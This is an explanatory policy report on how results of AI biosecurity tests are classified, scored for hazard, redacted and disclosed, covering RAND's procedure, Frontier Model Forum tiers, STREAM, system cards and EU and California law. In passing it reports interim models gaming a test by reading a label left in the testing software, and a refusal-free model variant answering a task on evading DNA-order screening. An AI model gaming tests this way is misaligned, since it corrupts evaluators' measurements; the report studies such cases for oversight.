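| Users' conversations | Anthropic | No conversations for the validation test |
| Invented test prompts | Anthropic | The classifier's results, for checking |

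Anthropic built the classifier from the list. It then used the NNSA's examples to generate hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that the company made up the prompts instead of using real conversations, to protect privacy.

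The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. For all three figures to hold, roughly three-quarters of the 300 prompts must have been concerning. That leaves about 80 harmless prompts, too few to rule out a low rate of false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them almost half the time. On a public service, where most questions about nuclear subjects are innocent, even a 1% rate could produce many false alarms.

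Some false alarms followed, including those about the Middle East, and Anthropic found real conversations more complicated than its invented ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it is hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb. Anthropic still reports that the classifier works well on the share of traffic it monitors, but gives no error rate for that traffic.

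The exchange was more convincing as a way of handling records. The NNSA turned what it had learned from secret sessions into a list that people without clearance could use, so a safeguard improved without anyone releasing a transcript. But without the transcripts, outsiders can't check the NNSA's conclusions about Claude. Anthropic's account also leaves out how long the agency keeps the sessions and whether any of the company's staff have read one.

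### Why biology has no equivalent rule

No US law makes biological information secret from the moment someone creates it. Ordinary classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it normally doesn't cover the results of a company's private test. If a developer's model produces a new toxin design, the developer can generally decide which employees read it, subject to export controls on sharing it with foreigners.

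The difference is partly historical. Nuclear weapons came out of a secret government project, so Congress could restrict knowledge that was already secret. Biological knowledge comes from universities, hospitals and companies all over the world, and the same fact about a virus may be useful for both a weapon and a vaccine. A rule that made such facts secret as soon as they were discovered would restrict a large part of medicine.

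The danger of the information doesn't explain the difference, because the strictest secrecy law seems to cover the field in which information alone helps an attacker least. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, which draws on workshops held in 2025, concludes that the main obstacle for a would-be nuclear attacker is getting the material. It describes harmful knowledge as easier to identify in biology and chemistry. The comparison is loose because the workshops dealt with theft and sabotage at civilian sites and avoided weapon design.

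Copying the nuclear rule would also make biology tests harder to run. The Forum describes secrecy as a significant barrier for AI companies, because they can't design a realistic test or set a sensible danger threshold without knowing the threats. It wants nuclear-risk tests that use no classified information. Under a born-secret rule for biology, testers at AI companies and at SecureBio might need clearances to read their own results. Foreign scientists who needed a warning could be shut out, as they nearly were with H5N1.

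Biosecurity testers could adopt the NNSA's method of exchange without the law. A government body could test models in its own secure environment, then give developers a list of warning signs and check their filters against invented prompts. The body would need to know more about biological weapons than the developers do, and the developers would have to trust its judgement without seeing its evidence. The list would work best for known dangers, because an idea that first appeared in a model's answer would not be on it until someone had read the transcript and recognised the idea as new.

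## RAND's procedure for deciding whether a finding may be released

Somebody has to decide case by case whether a biological finding may be released, whereas nuclear secrecy law restricts bomb designs automatically. RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, has published a procedure for making that decision. Atanda and colleagues posted it in October 2025 as a working paper, without peer review. They wrote it for the center's own projects, many of which are not covered by federal lists of dangerous pathogens, and they hope other institutions will adapt it.

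Few alternatives to RAND's procedure cover work done on a computer. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026), written for research funders, still has no finished rules for projects without laboratory work.

James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told a National Academies workshop that without an agreed procedure, the most cautious reviewers can have outsized influence, because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. When Twist and Microsoft wanted to publish a report on a pilot project, he said, the reviewers' opinions varied widely, depending on how much risk each tolerated. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary and a structured way to argue about such decisions.

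### The forms and the people who fill them in

The lead researcher completes the first form while writing the project proposal. It has ten questions and usually takes less than half an hour. If the project might produce an information hazard, the researcher describes the information, the harm it could do, who could exploit it and how severe the result might be. The researcher also proposes ways to reduce the risk and explains how the team plans to share its findings. Separate questions cover the benefits of the information, including any help it would give people defending against the same harm.

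The center's leadership reads the form with the proposal and decides whether the project can go ahead. It can also pause or stop a project later, even one that already has funding.

The second form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The team submits it within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the project's midpoint, because by then the team should have a clearer idea of the hazards the work will produce. Four questions are about how likely various risks are. Six more cover export controls and the current ability to limit, prevent, detect and trace misuse. Researchers may know little about these subjects, so Atanda and colleagues accept "I don't know" as an answer and expect the leadership to look more closely.

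At the end of the project, before publication, the team fills in both forms again. The leadership compares the new answers with the old ones, looks for unexpected hazards and agrees with the lead researcher on what to release.

In difficult cases, the leadership can call in an independent review entity, a group of experts from inside and outside the organisation. The group can recommend publishing everything, removing the methods, restricting the audience or abandoning the work, but the leadership makes the decision.

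Starting this early fits NSABB's advice in the H5N1 dispute. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist and founding member of the board, also argued at the National Academies workshop that the publication stage is too late to start.

### From scores to actions

The team scores each relevant answer on the second form from 1 to 5. Likelihood scores range from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), and consequence scores range from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

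Atanda and colleagues took the likelihood scale from ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for US intelligence analysts. The original has seven bands. RAND merged the lowest two and the highest two, which gives these ranges:

| Score | Meaning | Probability | Top of the band divided by the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost no chance or very unlikely | 1–20% | 20 |
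| 2 | Unlikely | 20–45% | 2.3 |
| 3 | Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 1.2 |
| 4 | Likely | 55–80% | 1.5 |
| 5 | Very likely or almost certain | 80–99% | 1.2 |

The team then averages the four likelihood scores. It does the same for consequences, using four of the six questions about controls and defences. Next it converts the two averages into "anchored" scores. Atanda and colleagues leave the rule for this conversion to separate scoring forms. A five-by-five matrix, with likelihood on one side and consequence on the other, assigns each pair of anchored scores to a risk group, and each group has a recommended action:

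| Risk group | Disclosure risk | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Some | Proceed, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Major | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Major | Do not do the research |

The paper's example is a hypothetical study with an anchored likelihood of 3 and an anchored consequence of 2. That puts it in the intermediate group, so the team can continue the study and publish its results, but not the methodology or the sensitive datasets.

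The matrix has no score for benefits, so a finding's usefulness to doctors does not change its score. Atanda and colleagues call the risk group the primary consideration but not the only one, and they leave the leadership to weigh the benefits described on the forms.

The paper also uses the same label, "major", for work that may continue and for work that must not start. Its summary allows high-risk projects to publish without sensitive details, but its table of actions forbids them to release any results publicly. An institution would have to settle such points before adopting the procedure.

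### Scoring the invented trajectory

The invented trajectory contains a twelve-step plan, and one step is an unpublished change that no laboratory has tried. Suppose the lead researcher scores only that change. She thinks misuse is very unlikely because the change may not work, so her likelihood scores are 1, 1, 2 and 1, an average of 1.25. The plan involves a pathogen on an official control list and she thinks the defences are weak, so her consequence scores are 5, 5, 4 and 5, an average of 4.75. If anchoring means rounding to the nearest whole number, the final scores are 1 for likelihood and 5 for consequence.

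According to Atanda and colleagues, severe but quite unlikely events can fall into the intermediate group. The recommendation would then be to publish the finding without the hazardous details.

A colleague disagrees with her on both points. He thinks someone may well try the step but that it would do little damage. His likelihood scores of 3, 3, 4 and 2 average 3, and his consequence scores of 2, 2, 1 and 3 average 2. The paper's own example has the same two averages, so he also arrives at the intermediate group.

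The two now have the same instruction, although one fears a catastrophe and the other only minor harm. This makes it easier to reach a decision, but anyone who sees only the risk group will not know that they disagreed.

Averaging can also hide a warning within one person's answers. Three scores of 1 and one score of 5 average 2, which means "unlikely". The bacterial pilot's rule for discarding outlying scores had a similar weakness.

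The intermediate action suits a scientific paper, because an editor can remove the methods section and leave the findings. A trajectory consists almost entirely of methods, so removing them leaves little more than a score and a sentence or two for the system card.

### A hundredfold difference within one score

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose that misuse of either of two findings would injure a million people. If the probability of misuse is 0.01% for the first and 1% for the second, the expected harm is 100 injuries for the first and 10,000 for the second. Both probabilities get a likelihood score of 1, so the two findings get the same rating in the matrix.

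Atanda and colleagues use the same two percentages to make this point and concede that the method is weakest for small probabilities. The problem is larger than their example suggests, because the lowest band extends up to 20%, where the expected harm would be 200,000 injuries. Across the middle band, from 45% to 55%, the expected harm rises only from 450,000 to 550,000 injuries. The scale is therefore most precise around even odds and least precise for rare disasters, which are the main worry in biosecurity.

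The consequence scale adds to the distortion. Suppose the colleague's score of 2 stands for 100 injuries. At a probability of 50%, the expected harm is 50 injuries. The lead researcher's catastrophe, at a probability of 1%, has an expected harm of 10,000 injuries, which is 200 times as many, but both cases are in the intermediate group.

These are general weaknesses of risk matrices. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. If more severe hazards tend to be less likely, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Biological findings may well fit that pattern. Like RAND, the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI includes a matrix of probability and impact in its toolkit, *Biosecurity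 Risk Assessment in the Life Sciences* (2023).

For unlikely but severe cases, Atanda and colleagues recommend careful judgement, which may include calculating the expected harm directly and comparing it with other rare disasters. Direct calculation avoids the bands but still requires a probability, and nobody knows whether the chance that someone misuses an untested design is 0.01% or 1%. Writing "between 0.01% and 1%" is more informative than writing "1", because the range shows the next reader how far better evidence could change the decision.

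There is no published evidence that two teams would score the same project alike. RAND tried the questions in a tabletop exercise and in dry runs on its own projects, but the paper doesn't report how closely the participants agreed.

### Researchers and leaders as judges of their own work

The procedure depends on the lead researcher's answer to the first question. If that answer is "no", the researcher skips the follow-up questions about the hazard. The leadership has to agree, but it relies largely on what the researcher has written. One passage in the paper says the process then ends early, but another requires the second form for every approved project.

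The lead researcher is a good person to ask first because they know the work best. Their answer is still worth checking, because they also want to finish the project and publish it, and so may understate the hazard. Researchers can also overestimate a hazard, as Stephen Arnon did when he believed that no available antitoxin worked against his botulinum toxin. A form that only he and his managers read would probably have contained the same error.

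Other institutions, such as Penn State, require a second opinion. The researcher there also makes the first assessment, but a review body must then decide for itself whether the proposal falls under the federal categories of risky research, according to the university's *PI Self Assessment Form*. At RAND, the leadership convenes the review entity only when it sees a need, so a hazard that both the researcher and the leadership overlook never reaches the outside experts.

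The center makes all decisions internally. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that self-governance can fall short, and they suggest that institutions appoint someone to monitor compliance and consider publishing anonymised cases or statistics. In *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*, Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) argue instead for fully independent governance. Gerald Epstein, a co-author of that paper, also commented on RAND's draft.

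Deciding internally has the advantage that fewer people see the hazardous material. But an AI developer would have stronger conflicts of interest than RAND. A high score could delay a product, and a secrecy rule could hide an embarrassing result. If the developer's managers both set the score and controlled the transcript, nobody outside could tell whether they had withheld it to protect the public or the company.

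### Telling a government

RAND recommends sharing high-risk findings only with people who need them. Government agencies are obvious candidates, since they can order antitoxins or warn hospitals. But one member of RAND's expert panel cautioned that it is very difficult to control where information goes once a government receives it, even on a need-to-know basis.

The finder may also lose control of the information. One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews from a careers-advice organisation, explains that anyone who discovers a new vulnerability under a government contract has to classify it according to an official guide, which could stop them from warning colleagues who lack clearances. The same expert wants guidelines for researchers outside government, so that they can report a problem to the people able to fix it.

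The panel member's caution supports limiting what a government receives at first, but it is a poor reason to withhold everything. The CDC, for example, could not test the botulinum antitoxin until it had the strain. An AI developer could begin by telling an agency what kind of hazard it has found and which defence might fail. Before the developer sends any details, the two could agree on which named people may read them and how they will be stored.

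### Storage, deletion and thousands of outputs

Atanda and colleagues explain how to decide who may learn of a finding, but set no rules for where to keep it, how to log access or when to delete it. They suggest that institutions keep internal logs of their decisions and reasons, but don't say for how long.

The completed forms also need protection, because each one describes the dangerous information, the people who might exploit it and the weak points in the defences against it. A carefully completed form could therefore be more useful to an attacker than the file it assesses. Each project can produce four such forms, and the team may copy its earlier answers into the later ones.

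The larger difficulty for AI testing is the number of outputs, because the procedure suits a project with one or a few main findings. The two forms together take about an hour and a half, so completing them for each of the 942 responses in the bacterial pilot would take about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. A tester would instead have to complete the forms once for the whole test, then use a program or the graders to pick out the outputs that need individual scores. People would also have to read a random sample of the remaining outputs to find out what this sorting missed.

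The tester shouldn't average the scores across outputs, because how well to protect an archive should depend on its most dangerous file.

Even that rule can underestimate the risk from a large archive. Suppose each of 1,000 untested designs has a 0.1% chance of working, independently of the others. Scored separately, each design would get a likelihood of 1. But the chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, which would get a score of 4. Misuse is less likely than that, because someone would have to steal the archive and find the right design. Still, the archive needs its own score, as does any set of files that is dangerous only when combined.

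The timing would also have to change. Eight weeks is far too long for a test that lasts one week. The midpoint deadline helps, but a model can produce everything of concern on the first night, so the tester needs to settle storage, access and deletion on the first form, before the first run.

RAND's action for critical risks is not to do the research, which also works only if the finding doesn't exist yet. Once a model has written a dangerous design, the tester can stop the remaining runs but still has to decide whether to keep the file.

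## What developers publish: the Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

RAND's procedure covers one finding at a time, but AI companies also have a general guide to what they should tell the public about a biology test. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, published this guide, a brief on reporting tiers, on March 18, 2025. The brief is based on discussions with experts, reflects the companies' early thinking and is not binding. The Forum intended to refine it, but its *Publications* page still listed only the original in September 2026.

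### Public, trusted and private

The brief sorts information about a test by audience. An asterisk marks the items whose tier can change with the result.

| Tier | Audience | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, field of biology, outline of the methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested\*, sample tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
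| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis\*, enhancements to the model\* |
| 3 | Those who need the information to act, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national-security agency | Specific weaknesses of a model\*, training data, private question sets |

A threat model describes who might attack, how, and with what help from AI. Enhancements are ways to make a model more capable, such as giving it extra tools or training it further.

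The Forum says developers should move information to a wider audience only when they are highly confident that this won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. It still wants public reports to include an example question from each benchmark, with details such as the name of a virus removed. If people also took the test, it wants their scores next to the model's.

The experts disagreed about whether developers should publish details of enhancements. Many thought they should, because a score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the testers pushed the model. But a description of what worked could also help someone misuse the model. The Forum put the details in the middle tier and suggested that developers publish something less specific, such as the number of hours the testers spent.

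### When the result changes the tier

A developer would normally name the model it tested, but the Forum advises against this if the test finds a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Elsewhere in the brief, it recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help. The brief therefore supports either choice when an open-source model has such a weakness. Ackerman and colleagues left theirs unnamed.

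Details of how to exploit a particular model stay in the private tier at first. The Forum suggests that developers may share them more widely once they have fixed the weakness or after a set time, such as 12 months. This resembles the coordinated disclosure that Microsoft's team borrowed from software security, except that nobody outside the company sets the deadline. The brief doesn't explain why 12 months would be long enough, or whether "more widely" means the trusted networks or everyone. A fix can't reach copies that people have already downloaded, so for an open model the delay may protect very little.

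Some experts argue that a developer should publish more when it claims its model lacks a dangerous ability than when it finds that the model has one. If the ability is absent, the test details should contain little that would help an attacker, and outsiders need them to check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer might publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

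Commercial incentives support this argument. A finding of inability makes a model easier to release, so outsiders have more reason to question it than a finding of ability, which creates work for the company. But a model that usually fails can still occasionally give a dangerous answer, and the same model can receive both findings. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. Because the tests behind the second finding involve new weapons, their records may be among the most sensitive the company holds, even though they support a finding of inability. The argument is therefore a good reason to publish methods and scores, but not answers.

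### The invented trajectory

The Forum classified kinds of information about a test, not the raw record, so much of a trajectory has no place in the tiers.

| Part | What the brief covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The instructions, as a sample task: public if the developer removes the pathogen's name and other hazardous details, otherwise restricted | Little |
| Reasoning | Nothing directly | The comparison of approaches and the first sketch of the changed step |
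| Tool calls | The fact that the agent had web search and a workspace: trusted networks, or everyone if described in outline | The eleven searches and the program |
| Output | The score, as part of the main findings: public | The twelve-step plan |
| Grader's notes | The interpretation of the result: trusted networks | The correction to one step and the comment on another |

The nearest category for the plan is "specific model vulnerabilities", which includes a tendency to produce hazardous information. That would put the plan in the private tier, which seems right. But the category exists to protect people while a developer repairs a model, and anyone who had read the changed step would no longer need the model. If the developer trained the model to refuse this kind of task, the vulnerability would be fixed and the Forum would allow the developer to share information about it more widely,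 even though the step would still be just as dangerous.

The brief's warning about findings that confirm a specific new threat doesn't clearly apply either, because nobody has confirmed that the changed step works. A developer would have to decide for itself how to treat a plausible but untested idea.

The private tier could also exclude people who might help, such as a scientist who works on treatments. That scientist would normally belong to a trusted network, but the Forum reserves private information for those responsible for guarding against the model's risks. It is unclear whether that includes a university laboratory.

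### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* starts from what a reader needs in order to judge a test. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Stanford and elsewhere wrote it after consulting 23 outside experts, including some at AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall under six headings: the threat, how the test was built and marked, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the scores, the comparison with human performance, and the interpretation of the results. A developer's report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

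Several criteria address problems that an average score can hide. McCaslin and colleagues expect developers to report the highest score as well as the mean in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can matter more than many harmless ones. They also ask developers to state how far the graders agreed, whether anyone disputed the interpretation of the results, what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and how much time was allowed for interpretation before release.

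Like the Forum, McCaslin and colleagues ask for a sample question. They also ask for a sample answer, and they allow the developer to black out major parts of both. Their invented example blacks out the pathogen and roughly 1,050 words of the answer. A reader can still see what kind of work the question requires, how detailed the answer was and that the question was of about average difficulty for the test. A specialist would learn little from the example about how to do the work, though the choice of topic could still be an attention hazard.

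*STREAM (ChemBio)* differs most from the Forum's brief in how it treats withheld details. A developer loses no points for withholding something dangerous if it gives the details to an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, and that body provides a statement about them for the report. The Forum doesn't ask developers to say what they have withheld or to let anyone check the reason.

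STREAM covers benchmarks, not red-teaming or controlled studies, and it counts only what appears in the developer's own report. It measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test, since the description would let readers see that it was bad.

### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, published in October 2025, applied the STREAM standard to three of the most detailed reports available, all from that spring: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, then the whole team settled any differences. They also invited the companies' safety teams to object.

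The comparison used 23 criteria, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as human or automated marking. Across all tests, the reports together at least partly met 16 of the 23, including eight in full. No report met the other seven. On single tests, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

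None of the reports included an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete description of the evidence that would have overturned the conclusion. Developers may have had security reasons for the first two omissions, but some of the other gaps are harder to defend.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When researchers added published scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On one test the experts had answered a harder version, so that comparison favors the model. The original chart showed steady progress, but not that the model had reached expert level.

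In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting that asked the model to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio later recommended a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version did not show this improvement, though OpenAI couldn't have followed advice that SecureBio had not yet published.

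The sample is small, all three reports are now more than a year old, and some of the most sensitive tests are left out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that automatically marked benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It found too little information about the other kinds of test to interpret their results. Outsiders therefore had the most difficulty assessing red-teaming and controlled studies, which produce the most detailed transcripts.

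### System cards in 2026

Developers have since become more open about some things. The biology section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, includes a test in which the model finds mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI gives the number of questions (156), explains who wrote them and reports that 12 scientists with PhDs took the test for comparison. Astra scored 48.4%, well above the scientists' 80th percentile score of 36.4%.

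OpenAI also describes four tests of skills related to designing new biological agents. It publishes a threshold for each, which is part of the information readers would need to judge when a conclusion should change. Astra scored below all four thresholds. OpenAI concedes that the thresholds for the three newest tests were hard to set and expects to revise them. None of these descriptions includes a sample question or answer.

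The card also shows why transcripts are worth reading. OpenAI retired an older test in which the model had to pick out proteins that bind to a target, without knowing how many there were. Transcripts showed that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from a label left in the testing software.

OpenAI's 2026 card also summarises outside testing by SecureBio, which tested Astra before release, including a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse. On a task about getting past the screening of DNA orders, the helpful-only version gave the first answer SecureBio had seen receive full credit, although SecureBio's experts weren't sure the answer would be practical. OpenAI withheld the method but named the model and the type of task. That is arguably more than the Forum's tiers allow, since the middle tier covers even anonymous reports that a model can be exploited. However,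 the public can't use the helpful-only version, and companies that screen DNA orders benefit from the warning.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, published separately from OpenAI's own account, covers an earlier OpenAI model and includes results that a company might have preferred to leave out. SecureBio tested the model's safeguards after its limited release in June 2026 and found that it refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. SecureBio also reports that, with the outer filters switched off, the model sometimes included potentially hazardous information in its answers. The public summary gives the topic of one such answer but doesn't quote it.

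The table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 system card lists virology tasks, controlled trials, expert red-teaming and a separate round of red-teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that at least a dozen experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them. Readers can't tell from the median whether any expert gave it a 4.

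### Private question sets

Only a small group may see the questions in many of these tests, most often to prevent contamination. Questions published online can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well from memory. To avoid this in the test on laboratory mistakes, OpenAI asked scientists to write down procedures they had used themselves and to change at least several steps in any that came from a publication. The three newest design tests use unpublished results from outside laboratories for the same reason.

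Keeping test tasks secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them. SecureBio regularly compares models' scores on tasks it shares with developers against their scores on tasks it shares with nobody. A model that does much better on the shared tasks was probably trained on them or on very similar ones.

The questions can also be hazardous even without the answers, as a red-teamer's prompts can. In other cases, a company has paid for the questions and doesn't want competitors to get them for free.

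This secrecy makes the tests harder for outsiders to interpret. In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, including the steps needed to make one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that a reader can't tell whether these questions asked the model to recall facts or to plan, or whether a good answer was a summary or a detailed procedure. Publishing one redacted example would clear up much of this, with little risk of contamination, because the developer could drop that question from the test.

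Sharing a set among developers is a middle course. The Forum generally keeps private sets in the third tier but accepts that evaluators may want to share some of them with trusted networks. The major developers already share SecureBio's virology test through the Forum, according to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in *Biological weapons development*, a TakeOverBench page that tracks dangerous abilities in AI models. This lets readers compare models from different companies, but it requires trusting the developers not to train on the questions.

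One reason for secrecy can also stop applying while another remains. OpenAI thinks its test on laboratory mistakes may soon be too easy to be useful and is considering retiring it. If it does, contamination would no longer matter, and OpenAI could publish the questions unless some of them were hazardous.

### Hazard as a cover for weak evidence

A reader who finds a gap in a system card can't tell whether the developer left out information because it was dangerous or because the test was poor. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies in other industries that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. McCaslin and colleagues don't accuse AI developers of anything similar, but they want stronger reporting rules in place before such a case occurs.

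The Forum's brief allows developers to cite attention hazards as a reason to withhold even general information, such as the branch of biology a test covers or the participants' backgrounds. Since a developer doesn't have to announce that it has left something out, readers might not know that anything is missing.

Developers also withhold information for several reasons at once. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) opens with a note that the internal version contains more detail on three kinds of sensitive content: proprietary company information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. All three are understandable, but only the second protects the public. Readers can't tell from a general note like this which reason applies to which omission.

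A developer that published a model's most dangerous answers to prove the developer's own honesty could cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent. Instead, an independent reviewer can read the withheld material and tell the public whether it supports the developer's claims.

This works only if the reviewer also asks whether the material needed to be hidden. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses the part of a February 2026 Anthropic risk report that covers the danger of AI that automates research. The company's argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen. But METR states that it did not review whether leaving that evidence out of the report was appropriate.

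The 2025 comparison supports the objection in part. The human scores that Google DeepMind left out were already public, so hazard can't explain the omission. It doesn't look like concealment either, since anyone could have looked the scores up, and a team in a hurry could easily have left them out. Hazard is a more believable reason for withholding sample answers and the methods used to get past a model's refusals. A developer that withholds these can still publish how many experts marked the answers, how much they disagreed and which outside body has read the answers.

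## Laws that require records to be kept and allow redactions

The Forum's brief and STREAM are voluntary, but large AI developers are now also legally required to document their tests. The European Union has the most detailed rules. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. All of these laws let developers leave sensitive material out of public documents, but only the EU's rules mention trajectories. The drafters seem to have worried more about stolen models than about stolen test records.

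### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the "presumption of conformity" a strong incentive to sign, because regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

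By the time a signatory releases a model, it must give a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report includes all test results that matter for understanding the model's risks and explains how the developer ran and scored each test. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, "such as completions, generations, and/or trajectories". The developer must add any trajectory that materially affects the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can ask for more random samples later.

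Random selection stops a developer from choosing five flattering examples, but it is unlikely to find a rare dangerous answer. If one run out of 240 contained a new design, a random sample of five would include it only about 2% of the time. The duty to add important trajectories is therefore more useful for biology, though it relies on the developer to recognise them.

The developer must send the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. That exception would cover classified nuclear data but not material that the developer merely considers too dangerous to share. A trajectory with a plausible new weapon design should go to the AI Office in full, which is much more than the Forum or STREAM asks for.

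A developer could still reasonably leave out a grader's notes, because the Code doesn't define "trajectory" and the samples it asks for are of inputs and outputs. The Code also forbids signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without the evaluator's permission. This partly explains how SecureBio's private questions stay private on a developer's servers, although a promise is weaker than a technical barrier. It is unclear who would supply the five samples from such a test.

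Signatories to the Code must keep a detailed description of their tests, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. According to the Code, incident information should be collected early because it is often scattered and may have been lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident.

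A cautious developer would probably keep all its test transcripts for ten years, although it could write a detailed description of each test and then delete them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the ten-year rule more broadly, as covering detailed records of safety and risk management. The AI Office also has the right to ask for more samples, and the Code sets no deadline for these requests. That right would be of little use if the developer had already deleted the other runs.

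Article 78 of the AI Act, which the Code cites, requires officials who receive this material to keep it confidential, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. The Act sets no fixed date for deletion.

Developers must protect models more strictly than test records. Signatories must register every location where they store an unreleased model's weights, encrypt the weights and check the backgrounds of staff who could access them. General measures such as strong passwords protect the whole company network, but the European Commission includes none specifically for test transcripts. A company could therefore meet every requirement and still leave its most dangerous transcripts less secure than its weights.

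The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard, without having to explain what they removed. Public safety is not a separate ground for removal, but this rarely matters because the summary needs only high-level descriptions.

The Code gives independent researchers who test a released model some protection when a company wants to keep their findings quiet. Signatories can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. A new toxin design would probably qualify for a longer delay, and the Code doesn't limit how long that delay can last.

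### Redactions in California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, mainly affects companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it a "very light-touch approach". These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

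A developer may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

Requiring developers to explain their redactions is better than accepting a general note that mixes commercial secrets with hazardous information. Readers should be able to tell whether a developer blacked out a paragraph to protect the public or the company. But a developer could still argue that even naming the subject would create an attention hazard.

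These rules apply only to published documents, as Martinez (2025) points out in a law review post. A developer that publishes a sample answer with one step blacked out must explain the redaction and keep the full answer for five years, but SB 53 requires neither if the developer never publishes the answer. Leaving out an example is therefore easier than publishing a redacted one, although STREAM encourages developers to publish redacted examples rather than leave them out.

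Martinez also warns that the law may conflict with developers' confidentiality agreements with partners. The trade-secret ground for redaction covers only the developer's own secrets, so, read literally, it wouldn't cover a private question set that belongs to SecureBio. The developer can avoid the problem by leaving the questions out of its report.

Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law does not give state officials a general right to demand trajectories. The office must protect the summaries from unauthorised access and let only staff who need to know read them. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the law that Stephen Arnon feared would force the release of his botulinum sequence.

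The law still gives developers a reason to keep their transcripts. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company accused of misleading the public could use its transcripts to show why it believed its system card was accurate, although the transcripts could also help prove the case against it.

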